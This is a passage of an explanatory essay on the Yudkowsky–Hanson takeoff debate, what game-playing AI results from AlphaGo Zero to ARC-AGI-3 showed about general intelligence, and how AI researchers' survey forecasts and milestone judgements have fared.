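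The assumption is more plausible than he made it sound, because AlphaGo Zero practiced a huge amount in those three days, playing 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that is more than 12 years of thinking time, so DeepMind must have been running around 1,500 games at once. A laboratory that ran 1,500 month-long experiments at once would need about 270 years to complete 4.9 million of them. Faster thinking would not shorten the experiments, though a better algorithm might need far fewer.

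Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", since people can do many things that it can't. But he thought people could begin to settle the debate before anyone built a general AI. If general AI had to arrive slowly, one domain at a time, with help from a large market, he would not have expected even a narrow program to improve so much so quickly with such a simple design.

### Hanson's reply

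Hanson agreed that AlphaGo Zero deserved praise, but he saw it as one more simple, general tool that beats people at particular tasks. Computer scientists had already found many such tools. Computers can sort lists far faster than people can, for example, and linear regression, a basic statistical method, often predicts better than people do. These tools had not brought anyone close to AGI, and Hanson doubted that AlphaGo Zero was the last one needed to get there.

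He accepted that architecture can matter a lot in a simple tool. But he argued that programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of tools, and that their main difficulty is managing this complexity. He therefore wanted evidence about how complex broad systems are. The human brain is one such system, and the best broad AI systems would be others. We could learn little about them from a narrow program that relies mainly on one simple tool.

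In the discussion under his reply, one commenter argued that people's abilities in physics, chemistry and computer science all came from abilities that had evolved for something else, so a general AI might also acquire all three at about the same time. A second commenter, closer to Hanson's view, answered that the brain might be general in the way a toolbox is. Each tool does a small job, such as cutting or drilling, rather than building a whole wardrobe or chest of drawers, and the toolbox can handle many projects because those small jobs recur.

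Another commenter thought Hanson was treating the result as no evidence at all. Hanson replied by comparing it to a big terrorist attack, which is slight evidence that attacks are becoming more common. But every day without an attack is slight evidence that they aren't, he argued, so the record as a whole may show no trend.

Suppose powerful new tools turn up in 20% of years if they are becoming important enough to produce AGI suddenly, and in 10% of years if they aren't. A year with a discovery then favours the first possibility by 2 to 1, while a year without one slightly favours the second, by 9 to 8. One discovery in ten years gives a likelihood ratio of 2 × (0.8 ÷ 0.9)⁹, or about 0.7, which is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Three discoveries in ten years would give about 3.5, which is moderate evidence for it. The commenter and Hanson disagreed partly about what to count. The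 commenter considered AlphaGo Zero the third or fourth success of its kind, after image recognition and Atari games, while Hanson saw it as one addition to a long list.

Hanson also wrote that progress, averaged over all domains, had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries. That estimate looks much too long now that people are debating whether AGI has already arrived, but his argument about one narrow program doesn't depend on it.

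### The player and the procedure that trained it

One participant noticed that people were judging two different things, the trained network and the procedure that produced it. The network was another narrow success that had taken humans years of tinkering, but the procedure looked much more general.

Stronger evidence for the procedure came within two months. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind applied a similar procedure, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi and Go. Adapting earlier chess programs to another problem took a lot of human work, but AlphaZero's procedure could be run again with a different set of rules.

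AlphaGo Zero's procedure needs unusually convenient problems. It requires the complete state of the game, a manageable list of moves, and an exact prediction of what each move will do. One commenter suggested that a system like AlphaGo Zero could work out the rules of chemistry from those of physics. Another pointed out that Go is easy to simulate, but researchers struggle to simulate even simple atoms well.

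Takeoff also depends on who sets up each new task. If people have to choose the problem, build the simulator and adjust the training, abilities can spread to new domains only as fast as those people work. The participant who had distinguished the player from the learning procedure asked whether another AI might eventually do this work. If it could, a procedure that learns one task at a time might still lead to very broad abilities.

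### What evidence would change their minds?

A reader who leaned towards Hanson named two things that would shift them strongly towards Yudkowsky: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. The reader thought AlphaGo Zero might be part of such a record but was only one data point. Hanson called this a reasonable description of the most relevant evidence. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examples of single big innovations that greatly improved a system could also change Hanson's view of intelligence.

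Someone who expected any foom to be much smaller than Yudkowsky feared suggested that if researchers worked hard on networks that redesign themselves and saw no large improvements, that would be evidence against foom.

All these tests are hard to apply because people disagree about what counts as complex. AlphaGo Zero's program is short compared with an operating system, but its trained network contains a great deal of detail that nobody wrote. One commenter asked whether that learned detail should count. Counting it would make a simple program complex once it had absorbed a library, but excluding it would make nearly all of modern machine learning look simple.

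### How sudden was the progress in Go?

By DeepMind's ratings, the step to AlphaGo Zero was the smallest between versions. The program gained about 119 points a month between the matches against Fan and Lee, 112 a month from then until AlphaGo Master, and 36 a month over the nine months to AlphaGo Zero. These figures understate the improvement in the algorithms, because the later versions ran on far fewer chips. But they suggest rapid, fairly steady progress over two years rather than a sudden leap in October 2017.

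Progress was also gradual inside the training run. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain that each round of training improved the program by a small amount. This progress looked like a jump to outsiders who saw only the finished program. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* discusses whether there was ever a jump within DeepMind. It also quotes an argument that the original AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology yet broke the trend in Go. Small technical changes can therefore have large effects on what a program can do, even when no step inside the lab looks large.

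AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to measure sudden progress more systematically. It defines a discontinuity as progress that arrives well ahead of the previous trend, measured in years. For example, if a technology has been improving by 2 units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a 95-year discontinuity. The group calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large.

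The study covered 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Only ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century. Nuclear weapons, for example, represented about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. So large jumps happen, but they are uncommon even in trends chosen as likely to contain them.

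AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked at the ratings of the best chess programs on a Swedish list between 1984 and 2018, and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to about four years of progress, and new hardware explains part of it. Deep Blue's victory was famous because it passed the level of the world champion, but that level is not a special point on the curve of program ratings.

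The group did not complete a case study of Go, but its definition of a discontinuity can be used to roughly gauge the size of the jump. AlphaGo beat Lee about eight years earlier than Bostrom's 2014 estimate of about a decade implied. An eight-year lead is just below the threshold for a moderate discontinuity, and it shrinks after adjusting for hardware and recent progress, as Brundage proposed.

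AI progressed slowly across the full range of human ability in Go and chess. Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Chess programs took about 49 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). These histories do not fit well with Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would pass quickly through the human range. The last stretch was much quicker in Go, where programs were still at the level of strong amateurs a few years before AlphaGo.

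AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers whether AlphaZero was a jump in the ability to play several games with one system. The group had not investigated the claim, but said it would expect more jumps around AGI if this one proved real and if people had previously worked hard on the same measure. The second condition matters because progress can easily look sudden on a measure nobody had been trying to improve.

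### Christiano's gradual view

Paul Christiano, who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, also thought the amount of prior effort was crucial. He expected steady progress on problems that many people were already working on, which usually includes problems worth a lot of money. Transformative AI would be worth an enormous amount, so he expected many researchers to have found most of the easy improvements before it arrived.

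By this reasoning, a jump in Go is not very surprising. Go programs earned little money, and DeepMind put far more people on the problem than Facebook did. A well-funded team can leap ahead much more easily in a small field than in one where several companies are each spending billions.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this again over EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games well from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky first suggested that the reported result, if right, falsified Christiano's view. By one estimate, the best comparable version of DeepMind's MuZero would have needed about four times as much experience. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, so he did not consider another fourfold gain unusual. He also said that few people had been working on this problem. He would have been truly surprised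 if the new method had proved crucial for robotics, where much larger teams were competing.

Yudkowsky replied that the work that leads to AGI might also be something that few people had pursued for a couple of years. This is a disagreement about how well markets find promising ideas, which results in Go can't settle. AlphaGo Zero shows that one team can improve very quickly in a neglected field where a system can practice easily. Whether that could happen in a crowded field, or across the whole economy, depends on how many people are working on the problem and how easily systems can practice.

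### Later verdicts on the debate

Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, gave both sides new evidence. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, compares what the two men said between 2008 and 2013 with what happened. The reviewer thought Hanson had done slightly better overall.

Yudkowsky clearly won the argument over Cyc, a project to build AI by typing in millions of facts by hand. Hanson had thought it promising, but learning systems overtook it. Hanson did better on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's, but much of the progress after 2012 depended on huge increases in computing power. Hanson had also expected AI designs to become more alike, so that an improvement in one system would help others, and most leading systems did adopt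 the same basic design, the transformer.

AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4 are conflicting evidence about the value of human knowledge to AI. AlphaGo Zero used nothing people had learned about playing Go, while GPT-4 was trained on a large fraction of everything people had written and was far more general. The reviewer concluded that Hanson should get credit for this point if language models matter more for general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero does. The reviewer was unsure in 2023 whether they do, but the general-purpose models of 2026 make it look likely.

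Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture than he had expected a broad system to need, and that it generalised more widely than he had expected. He said that Hanson would have predicted separate training for many specific domains. The reviewer searched the roughly 700-page record of the debate and found no clear prediction by Yudkowsky that simple architectures would generalise so well.

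Readers of the review also disagreed on the score. One thought the reviewer was wrong to say that AI systems share knowledge easily, since developers usually retrain models instead of transferring what another model has learned. Another gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on short timelines and general architectures, and gave Hanson one on computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

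In a separate discussion, a commenter who had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's view after AlphaGo argued that deep learning had since contradicted both Yudkowsky and Hanson "in different ways". Language models are a good example. One fairly simple design handles many subjects, which Hanson had not expected. But training it took enormous amounts of computing power and human writing, and Yudkowsky had expected a good enough architecture to need much less of both.

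## Which later game results impressed safety researchers, and which did not?

Some of the people who played down AlphaGo's win had pointed out that Go has no hidden information. That objection did not apply to the next famous games. In StarCraft II and Dota 2, players see only part of the map and must act continuously, and in Diplomacy they have to negotiate. Between 2018 and 2022, developers built systems that played these games at a high level, but each system was built for a single game. In 2025, general-purpose models started to play games too, at first very badly. Safety researchers then had to decide whether they could learn more from a system that played one game very well or from a model that played badly but could also write software.

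### How AlphaStar learned StarCraft

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and armies, and try to destroy each other's base. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different buildings and units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), the paper on DeepMind's AlphaStar, estimates that the program has about 10^26 possible choices at each step. The program makes thousands of these choices in a typical ten-minute game before the result is known.

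AlphaGo Zero had started from random moves, but random play in StarCraft almost never leads to anything useful. AlphaStar therefore began by imitating recorded human games, which alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. It then improved through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, and DeepMind penalised it for straying too far from human play. In a smaller experiment, the full method produced an agent with an Elo rating of 1,540. An agent that learned without any human games reached 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" computer opponent.

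Self-play also works less well in StarCraft than in Go, because armies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post that accompanied the paper, explains that an agent practising against itself may switch from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, without ever getting better. DeepMind's solution was a league of agents with different jobs:

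- **Main agents** (three, one for each race) tried to beat everyone. They played most often against the opponents that gave them the most trouble.
- **Main exploiters** (three) played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** (six) looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

An exploiter served as a training partner that kept using the one trick that worked, so it didn't have to be a good all-round player. Training also added frozen copies of the agents to the league, which had almost 900 players after 44 days. A main agent that forgot how to beat an old strategy would start losing to one of these copies and have to relearn how to beat it.

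In the summer of 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's official server. The final version was rated above 99.8% of ranked players and reached Grandmaster with all three races. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that these games did not directly measure how AlphaStar would do against people who played it repeatedly and looked for flaws. Later attacks on KataGo showed that such a search can expose serious weaknesses.

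### Was AlphaStar better or just faster?

DeepMind first announced AlphaStar in January 2019, after the program beat two StarCraft professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. The game rewards speed, and many viewers suspected that AlphaStar had won simply by acting faster. In the announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind noted that the program took fewer actions per minute than either player and attributed the wins to better decisions.

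In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) checked this claim for AI Impacts, expecting the check to be easy. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and MaNa 270. But MaNa was busiest early in the game, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's actions were concentrated in battles, where they were fast and precise. Korzekwa also played one game normally and another with lots of pointless commands, which raised his rate from 50 to 130 actions per minute. He played about equally well in both.

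Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. In combat, the players typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute over five seconds, and he found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar peaked at almost 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. He concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but he thought the question was harder to settle than DeepMind's critics believed, because he had to judge which human actions were useful.

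MaNa, a professional StarCraft II player, won a live rematch against a version of DeepMind's AlphaStar that had to move its view around the map, as people do. That version had trained for half as long as the ones that had beaten him. MaNa also found a serious flaw in how it managed its units, which the earlier versions may have shared. It's unclear from one game whether he won because of the restricted view, the shorter training or the flaw.

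Before the Grandmaster games, DeepMind made AlphaStar view the map through the game's camera and limited it to 22 actions every five seconds, which makes speed a less convincing explanation for that result. Korzekwa still expected comparisons between AI and people to get harder, since tasks such as driving and writing novels have no clear winner. He concluded from AlphaStar that either AI could now plan ahead and balance competing priorities, or StarCraft II did not require those abilities as it had seemed to, at least not at a high level.

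### The argument about causal reasoning

Days after the Grandmaster paper appeared, the LessWrong post *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* argued that AlphaStar could not really plan. Its author, who had watched a lot of StarCraft, thought it a real achievement to get reinforcement learning (RL) to work with so many possible actions. He or she also thought AlphaStar must have learned concepts such as "attack that unit", not just "click on this spot".

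But the author saw little strategy in its games. AlphaStar carried out a few standard plans extremely well and seldom changed them in response to its opponent. In one game it surrounded its own new units with factories, so that they couldn't get out. Terran factories can fly, and a person would have lifted one out of the way. AlphaStar destroyed a factory, then began rebuilding it before the units could leave. (A reader who checked the replay found that this was a version from the middle of training, not the final one.)

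The author blamed a lack of causal reasoning, such as thinking "if I did this, they could do that, so I should do something else". AlphaStar's league worked more like evolution, in which agents with better strategies gradually replaced those with losing ones. The author thought that exploring as many strategies this way as people do might take more computing power than even DeepMind could supply. The author called causal reasoning "the biggest known unknown on the way to AGI" and said that known designs for reinforcement learning could never achieve it.

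Paul Christiano challenged this in the comments, asking what "genuine causal reasoning" meant. AlphaGo Zero's network played Go very well without searching ahead, even in positions it had never seen, so it couldn't have just memorised its moves. Christiano considered causal reasoning just another type of computation, which training could eventually find. AlphaStar's network had only about 80 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. His best guess was that matching a person would take between a trillion and a quadrillion, at least 12,500 times as many. He thought the big questions were how large the network had to be and whether it could learn by copying people, which takes fewer resources than trial and error.

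The author still expected general causal reasoning to need a new architecture. Another commenter asked why learning to act among so many possibilities wasn't itself progress toward AGI, since the real world offers even more. This is a good objection to the post's subtitle, because any general system would need that ability. The post's account of how AlphaStar played is persuasive, but its claims about what AlphaStar's methods could never do are much less so.

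The author had also accused DeepMind of giving up on beating the best players while appearing to claim victory. A newer version of AlphaStar then won four of five games against Serral, the 2018 world champion, and the author withdrew the accusation. The criticisms of AlphaStar's play held up better. The new version still placed buildings badly and reacted poorly late in the game, and another player at the same event beat it 7–3.

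### Scale in Dota 2 and engineering in Diplomacy

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight over a map in games that take tens of thousands of steps. In 2018, OpenAI announced OpenAI Five, a program that learned without any human games by playing about 180 years' worth against itself every day. Researchers had generally believed that such long games would require new ideas, such as systems that set themselves intermediate goals. OpenAI later said that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

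OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI then gave the public four days to look for weaknesses. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but 29 teams beat it.

In the LessWrong thread *OpenAI releases functional Dota 5v5 bot*, a strong amateur player found even the 2018 version of OpenAI Five "way more surprising" than the win at Go. Another reader thought a system that could learn many games of this kind would probably work in the real world too. Someone replied that OpenAI Five had needed hundreds of years of practice, which would be completely impractical without a simulator.

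Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety research, was unsure how the program was winning. It might have learned to reason, memorised thousands of workable strategies, or made up for poor planning with precise control of its characters. Only learning to reason would be much evidence of general intelligence, and it's impossible to tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

Meta's Cicero worried people for a different reason: it played Diplomacy, a game about forming alliances and breaking them at the right moment. Cicero combined a small language model, which wrote messages to the other players, with a separate planning engine. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular blog on AI and has played a lot of Diplomacy, argued in *On the Diplomacy AI* that the format of its games had helped it a great deal. Turns lasted five minutes, which gave people little time to negotiate with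 six rivals, while Cicero could send detailed messages to all of them. The games were also anonymous, so people couldn't tell which player was Cicero in order to exploit it, or hold a betrayal against it in the next game.

Mowshowitz also studied a game between one person and six copies of Cicero. The human player got into serious trouble, then recovered, partly by asking what a bot would do. The bots rarely retaliated after a betrayal, so the player could betray them with little risk. Mowshowitz found some parts of Meta's result surprisingly good and others surprisingly weak, and concluded that he "did not on net update much".

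Mowshowitz had called Cicero's strategy "lousy". In a comment on his blog, one of Cicero's developers replied that expert players considered the strategy extremely strong and thought the dialogue had more room for improvement. *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a 2024 study by Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, also rates Cicero's strategy above that of human players and questions how well it communicates. The study suggests that Cicero is a better planner than Mowshowitz thought, but a less frightening persuader than its success at Diplomacy might imply.

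In the LessWrong thread *Meta AI announces Cicero*, one commenter thought the Diplomacy result was "not much of an update on AI capabilities", because Meta had built a complicated, specialised system by hand instead of adapting a general model. Another thought the lack of new ideas made the result more worrying. In this commenter's view, fairly ordinary methods had succeeded at chess, Go, StarCraft, Dota and now Diplomacy sooner than expected, so matching people in every area might be easier than it looked.

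The writer Gwern predicted in 2020 that progress in language models would soon make Diplomacy feasible, and he credited Cicero's success to larger models and more computing power. He pointed out that Cicero's elaborate hand-built message filters removed only 15.5% of its messages. In later work, general-purpose language models played Diplomacy without special training and made promises, schemed and betrayed one another, which supports his view that the custom parts weren't essential.

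One LessWrong writer had promised to sound an alarm when AI reached human level at Diplomacy, and did so in *Human level Diplomacy was my fire alarm*, which gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. A commenter objected that a team had worked for three years on Cicero, the Diplomacy system, with data from 125,300 human games, and would probably have to retrain the whole system if the rules changed slightly. That is a good reason to treat Cicero as weak evidence about AGI, but it didn't rule out a simpler general system matching it a few years later.

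### Language models play Pokémon

Pokémon Red is a children's game from 1996 in which the player explores a small world, trains creatures and wins badges by defeating eight gym leaders. It has no time limit, and the penalty for losing a fight is small. In February 2025, Anthropic began publicly streaming its general-purpose model Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing the game. The model needed a harness (software that connects a model to a task), which sent it screenshots, let it keep notes and turned its replies into button presses.

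Claude won three badges but spent days wandering around one cave. Julian Bradshaw, who wrote about the stream on LessWrong that March, thought Claude was playing worse than a six-year-old would.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the companion game, Pokémon Blue, in May 2025, with more help than Claude had. An independent engineer had built a harness that gave Gemini a text map of the places it had explored, along with helpers for finding routes and solving puzzles. The first complete run took about 800 hours, during which the engineer kept changing the harness. A second run, with the harness left unchanged throughout, took about 400 hours. People usually need around 30. Because Gemini's and Claude's harnesses differed so much, the results don't show that Gemini was the better player.

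Readers who took the slow play as evidence that AGI was not near could point to Claude's mistakes. Claude knew plenty about Pokémon from text, yet it lost track of where it had been and repeated plans that had just failed. A worker with that weakness would struggle in any job that lasts for weeks, however well they did in exams.

Others blamed most of the trouble on poor vision and a short memory, and expected ordinary improvements to fix both. Gemini's success supports them to some extent, because a map helps a player remember but doesn't choose the next goal. But an engineer had to notice what the model was missing and build it, and an AI that could do the full range of human work would have to solve such problems itself.

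### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

The internet is full of advice on Pokémon, whereas *ARC-AGI-3* uses games that nobody has written about. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and offers a few buttons, with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to work out the rules by trying things, then complete a series of levels that build on one another. To keep the games distinct, the ARC Prize Foundation tested whether a single program could solve two of them and be at most half as long as two separate solutions joined together. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

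A player's score depends on how few actions it needs:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25% for that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last is worth five-fifteenths. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model completed.

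The foundation says that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The human figure in the formula comes from a middling performer among those who completed the level. Because it leaves out the people who failed, a score of 100% is better than a typical visitor to the test centre would get.

In March 2026, the four leading models that the foundation tested scored between 0.10% and 0.50%. A model would get 0.5% by completing only the easy first level of every five-level game, using about 3.7 times as many actions as the person. The strict formula lowered the scores somewhat, but the models also completed almost nothing.

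Researchers disagreed about the cause of the low scores. *DiG-bench* (2026) recast five of the public games as short strings of text and found that people took a median of 23 steps and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took 24. The same model had scored 0.40% on the official test, so its difficulty there may have been largely in seeing the board and reasoning about space. The comparison is rough, because some of the puzzles are spatial by nature and the public games are easier than the private ones used for official scores.

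The ARC Prize Foundation did not think that perception was the main obstacle. A custom harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% in one game without changing how the model received the images, but left it at 0.0% in another. The foundation concluded that a score achieved with a custom harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who designed the harness, and it doesn't allow custom harnesses on its official leaderboard.

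The foundation also ignores scores on the 25 public games, and released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. Developers still use those games to test new harnesses. For example, *VISTA* (2026) tests a visual harness on them with Claude Opus 5.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Such work can produce better tools, but a high score on the public games would not show that a model can handle games its designers haven't seen.

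Scores on the official test rose quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reported the same month, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. A score of 70.3% could mean that a model completed every level with about 19% more actions than the person, or that it played some games perfectly and failed others.

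Whether the 100% score should count depends on what the adapted setup did. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the adaptation preserved the model's reasoning between requests. This gives the model no hints about the games, and people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A model can score 100% only by completing every level of every game, so a trick that works on a few games can't explain the result. The standard setup is still better for comparing companies, because every model plays under the same conditions.

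A more serious doubt is whether the models had practised on similar games. Scores also rose quickly on the previous test in the series, which uses static puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%, and a year and a half later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. The foundation suspects that training on similar puzzles raised scores on that test, so it made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. But a company could generate thousands of practice games, and outsiders can't inspect the training data.

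In March, the foundation had cited models' limited ability to handle unfamiliar domains as "a key argument why they fall short of AGI". That argument was much weaker by November. However, the foundation never meant the test to be the final one. It expects the gap between AI and people to keep changing, and expects to need new tests as models improve.

Gary Marcus did not change his mind about AGI either. His doubts about open-ended work are reasonable, and a perfect score on small, tidy games doesn't resolve them. But to be consistent, anyone who took the scores below 1% as evidence that AGI was far off must count the later scores as evidence that it is nearer.

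The result also bears on the 2019 argument about AlphaStar. A player of these games must learn what its actions cause and then plan with that knowledge, which is close to the ability the LessWrong author found missing. Unless GPT-6.2 Astra depends on a fundamentally new design, its success favours Christiano's view that large enough networks can learn this ability.

### What made a game result count

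The game results that were harder for safety researchers to dismiss differed from the rest mainly in four ways: the model was general-purpose, had not been trained on the game, received little custom help, and succeeded consistently.

| Result | Practice at the game | General-purpose model? | Custom help | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II | Human games, then 44 days in the league | No | Direct list of visible units | Above 99.8% of ranked players, with exploitable habits |
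| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | Ten months of training | No | Direct access to game data | Won 99.4% of public games |
| Cicero, Diplomacy | 125,300 human games | No | Planning engine and message filters | Top tenth in short, anonymous games |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pokémon Blue | Mostly written knowledge | Yes | Map and route-finding helpers | Finished, very slowly |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Private games, though it may have practised on similar ones | Yes | None on the standard setup | 70.3%, or 100% with an adapted setup |

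Practice matters because it can let a model score well even if it learns slowly. A model that has never been trained on a game has to learn it during the test, so a good score is much harder to explain without some general ability.

When a general-purpose model improves at a game, the improvement is also more likely to carry over to other tasks. AlphaStar could only play StarCraft II, but a general-purpose model that gets better at exploring an unfamiliar game may also get better at exploring unfamiliar software. Researchers can test this directly by giving the same model both tasks.

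Custom help is harder to judge, because every model needs some software to connect it to a game. A useful measure is how much human work the next game would take. A setup that works unchanged for a hundred new games can reasonably be treated as part of the AI system, but if developers have to write new hints for each game, much of the credit belongs to the developers.

Consistency matters most outside games, where mistakes can have serious consequences and there may be no chance to start again. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will complete the job about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%.

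## What happened when safety researchers made forecasts and bets on milestones?

Members of the AI safety community have been collecting written forecasts for years. These are easier to check than someone's claim after a match that they saw the result coming. Some members have also bet against each other, and one wrote down in advance how much losing should change his mind.

### What machine-learning researchers expected

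The largest collection of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. Few of them work on safety. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

The first survey took place in May and June 2016, shortly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 researchers replied, 21% of those invited. Each considered a few of 32 tasks and estimated when AI would be able to do them. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year.

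In 2023 Patrick Levermore, of the research group Rethink Priorities, checked which tasks AI had publicly achieved by that February. For the game tasks, the forecasts and Levermore's (2023) verdicts were:

| Task | Respondents | Even chance by about | Achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 39 | 2019 | No |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 37 | 2020 | Yes |
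| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, from video of the screen | 24 | 2022 | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice | 33 | 2023 | No |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 38 | 2025 | No |
| Match a novice at a random computer game within 10 minutes | 44 | 2028 | No |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 42 | 2034 | No |

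The Go date is a forecast of when AI would win with a human amount of practice. AI Impacts added that condition because AlphaGo had already beaten Lee, and the date would look absurd without it. A note to respondents gave estimates of 50,000 games for Lee's lifetime and perhaps 100 million for AlphaGo. Even AlphaGo Zero, in three days of training, played about 98 times Lee's estimated total.

The StarCraft question also required the AI to play from video. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, but it received a list of visible units instead. People could therefore count the prediction that AI would master StarCraft by 2022 as a success or a failure, depending on how much of the question they remember.

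### The dispute over Atari

In 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline in all 57 games of the usual Atari benchmark. In *Atari early* (2020), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, examined each part of the Atari question's wording to work out whether this result settled it.

The baseline for at least 49 of the games came from a professional games tester, as the question required. But the tester had practised each game for only about two hours, and Grace easily found higher scores online. The question also ruled out "game-specific knowledge". That phrase has no exact meaning, but Grace thought Agent57 probably met this condition.

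The hardest phrase in the question was "all Atari games", because there are hundreds and Agent57 had played 57. Grace pointed out that the benchmark's creators had picked 50 of these at random from a longer list, so a system that could play all 57 could probably learn the rest. The question asked only what a rich lab could do within a year, and she concluded that the task was more likely than not to be feasible.

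Three years later, Levermore marked the same task as not achieved. His rule was stricter, because he counted only what a lab had publicly done. The median respondent who was asked for dates had given the task a 10% chance of being achieved within five years and a 50% chance within ten. Both readings are reasonable, but on Grace's, AI achieved the task early, while on Levermore's, the respondents were right to expect a wait.

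### How accurate were the forecasts?

Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks and that the respondents had expected about 9. He also calculated a Brier score for their forecasts. This is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

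The respondents scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task proportionally sooner. Levermore concluded that people should trust the researchers' forecasts slightly more than before.

Someone who had given every task a 30% chance would also have scored about 0.21. The respondents were good at guessing how many tasks AI would achieve, but the score is weak evidence that they knew which ones. Levermore penalised them somewhat by rounding their probabilities down instead of estimating the values between the dates they gave. The score is also sensitive to individual verdicts. Under his method the Atari forecast counts as 10%, so reversing the verdict on that task would raise the overall score by 0.025, erasing more than half of the respondents' lead over someone who always says 50%.

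Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding and more slowly in games and robotics. Progress in games may have been slow partly because labs lost interest. Once AlphaStar had made headlines, DeepMind had little reason to try to beat StarCraft champions with a system that played from video. This makes it hard to settle a forecast about what AI can do by looking at what labs have done.

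### All tasks in 45 years, all jobs in 122

The 2016 survey also asked some respondents when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave an even chance within 45 years. It asked others the same question about every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave an even chance within 122 years.

These answers are hard to reconcile. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do the job. But the two groups had approached the question differently. Those who forecast occupations had first thought about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then about a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the word "task" does not bring to mind.

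Asking for a probability instead of a date also changed the answers. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent asked for a date expected an even chance of the Go task within 8.5 years. The median respondent asked for probabilities gave it a 25% chance within 20 years and 60% within 50. If a change of wording can move a forecast by decades, it is hard to interpret a shift of a few years after a famous match.

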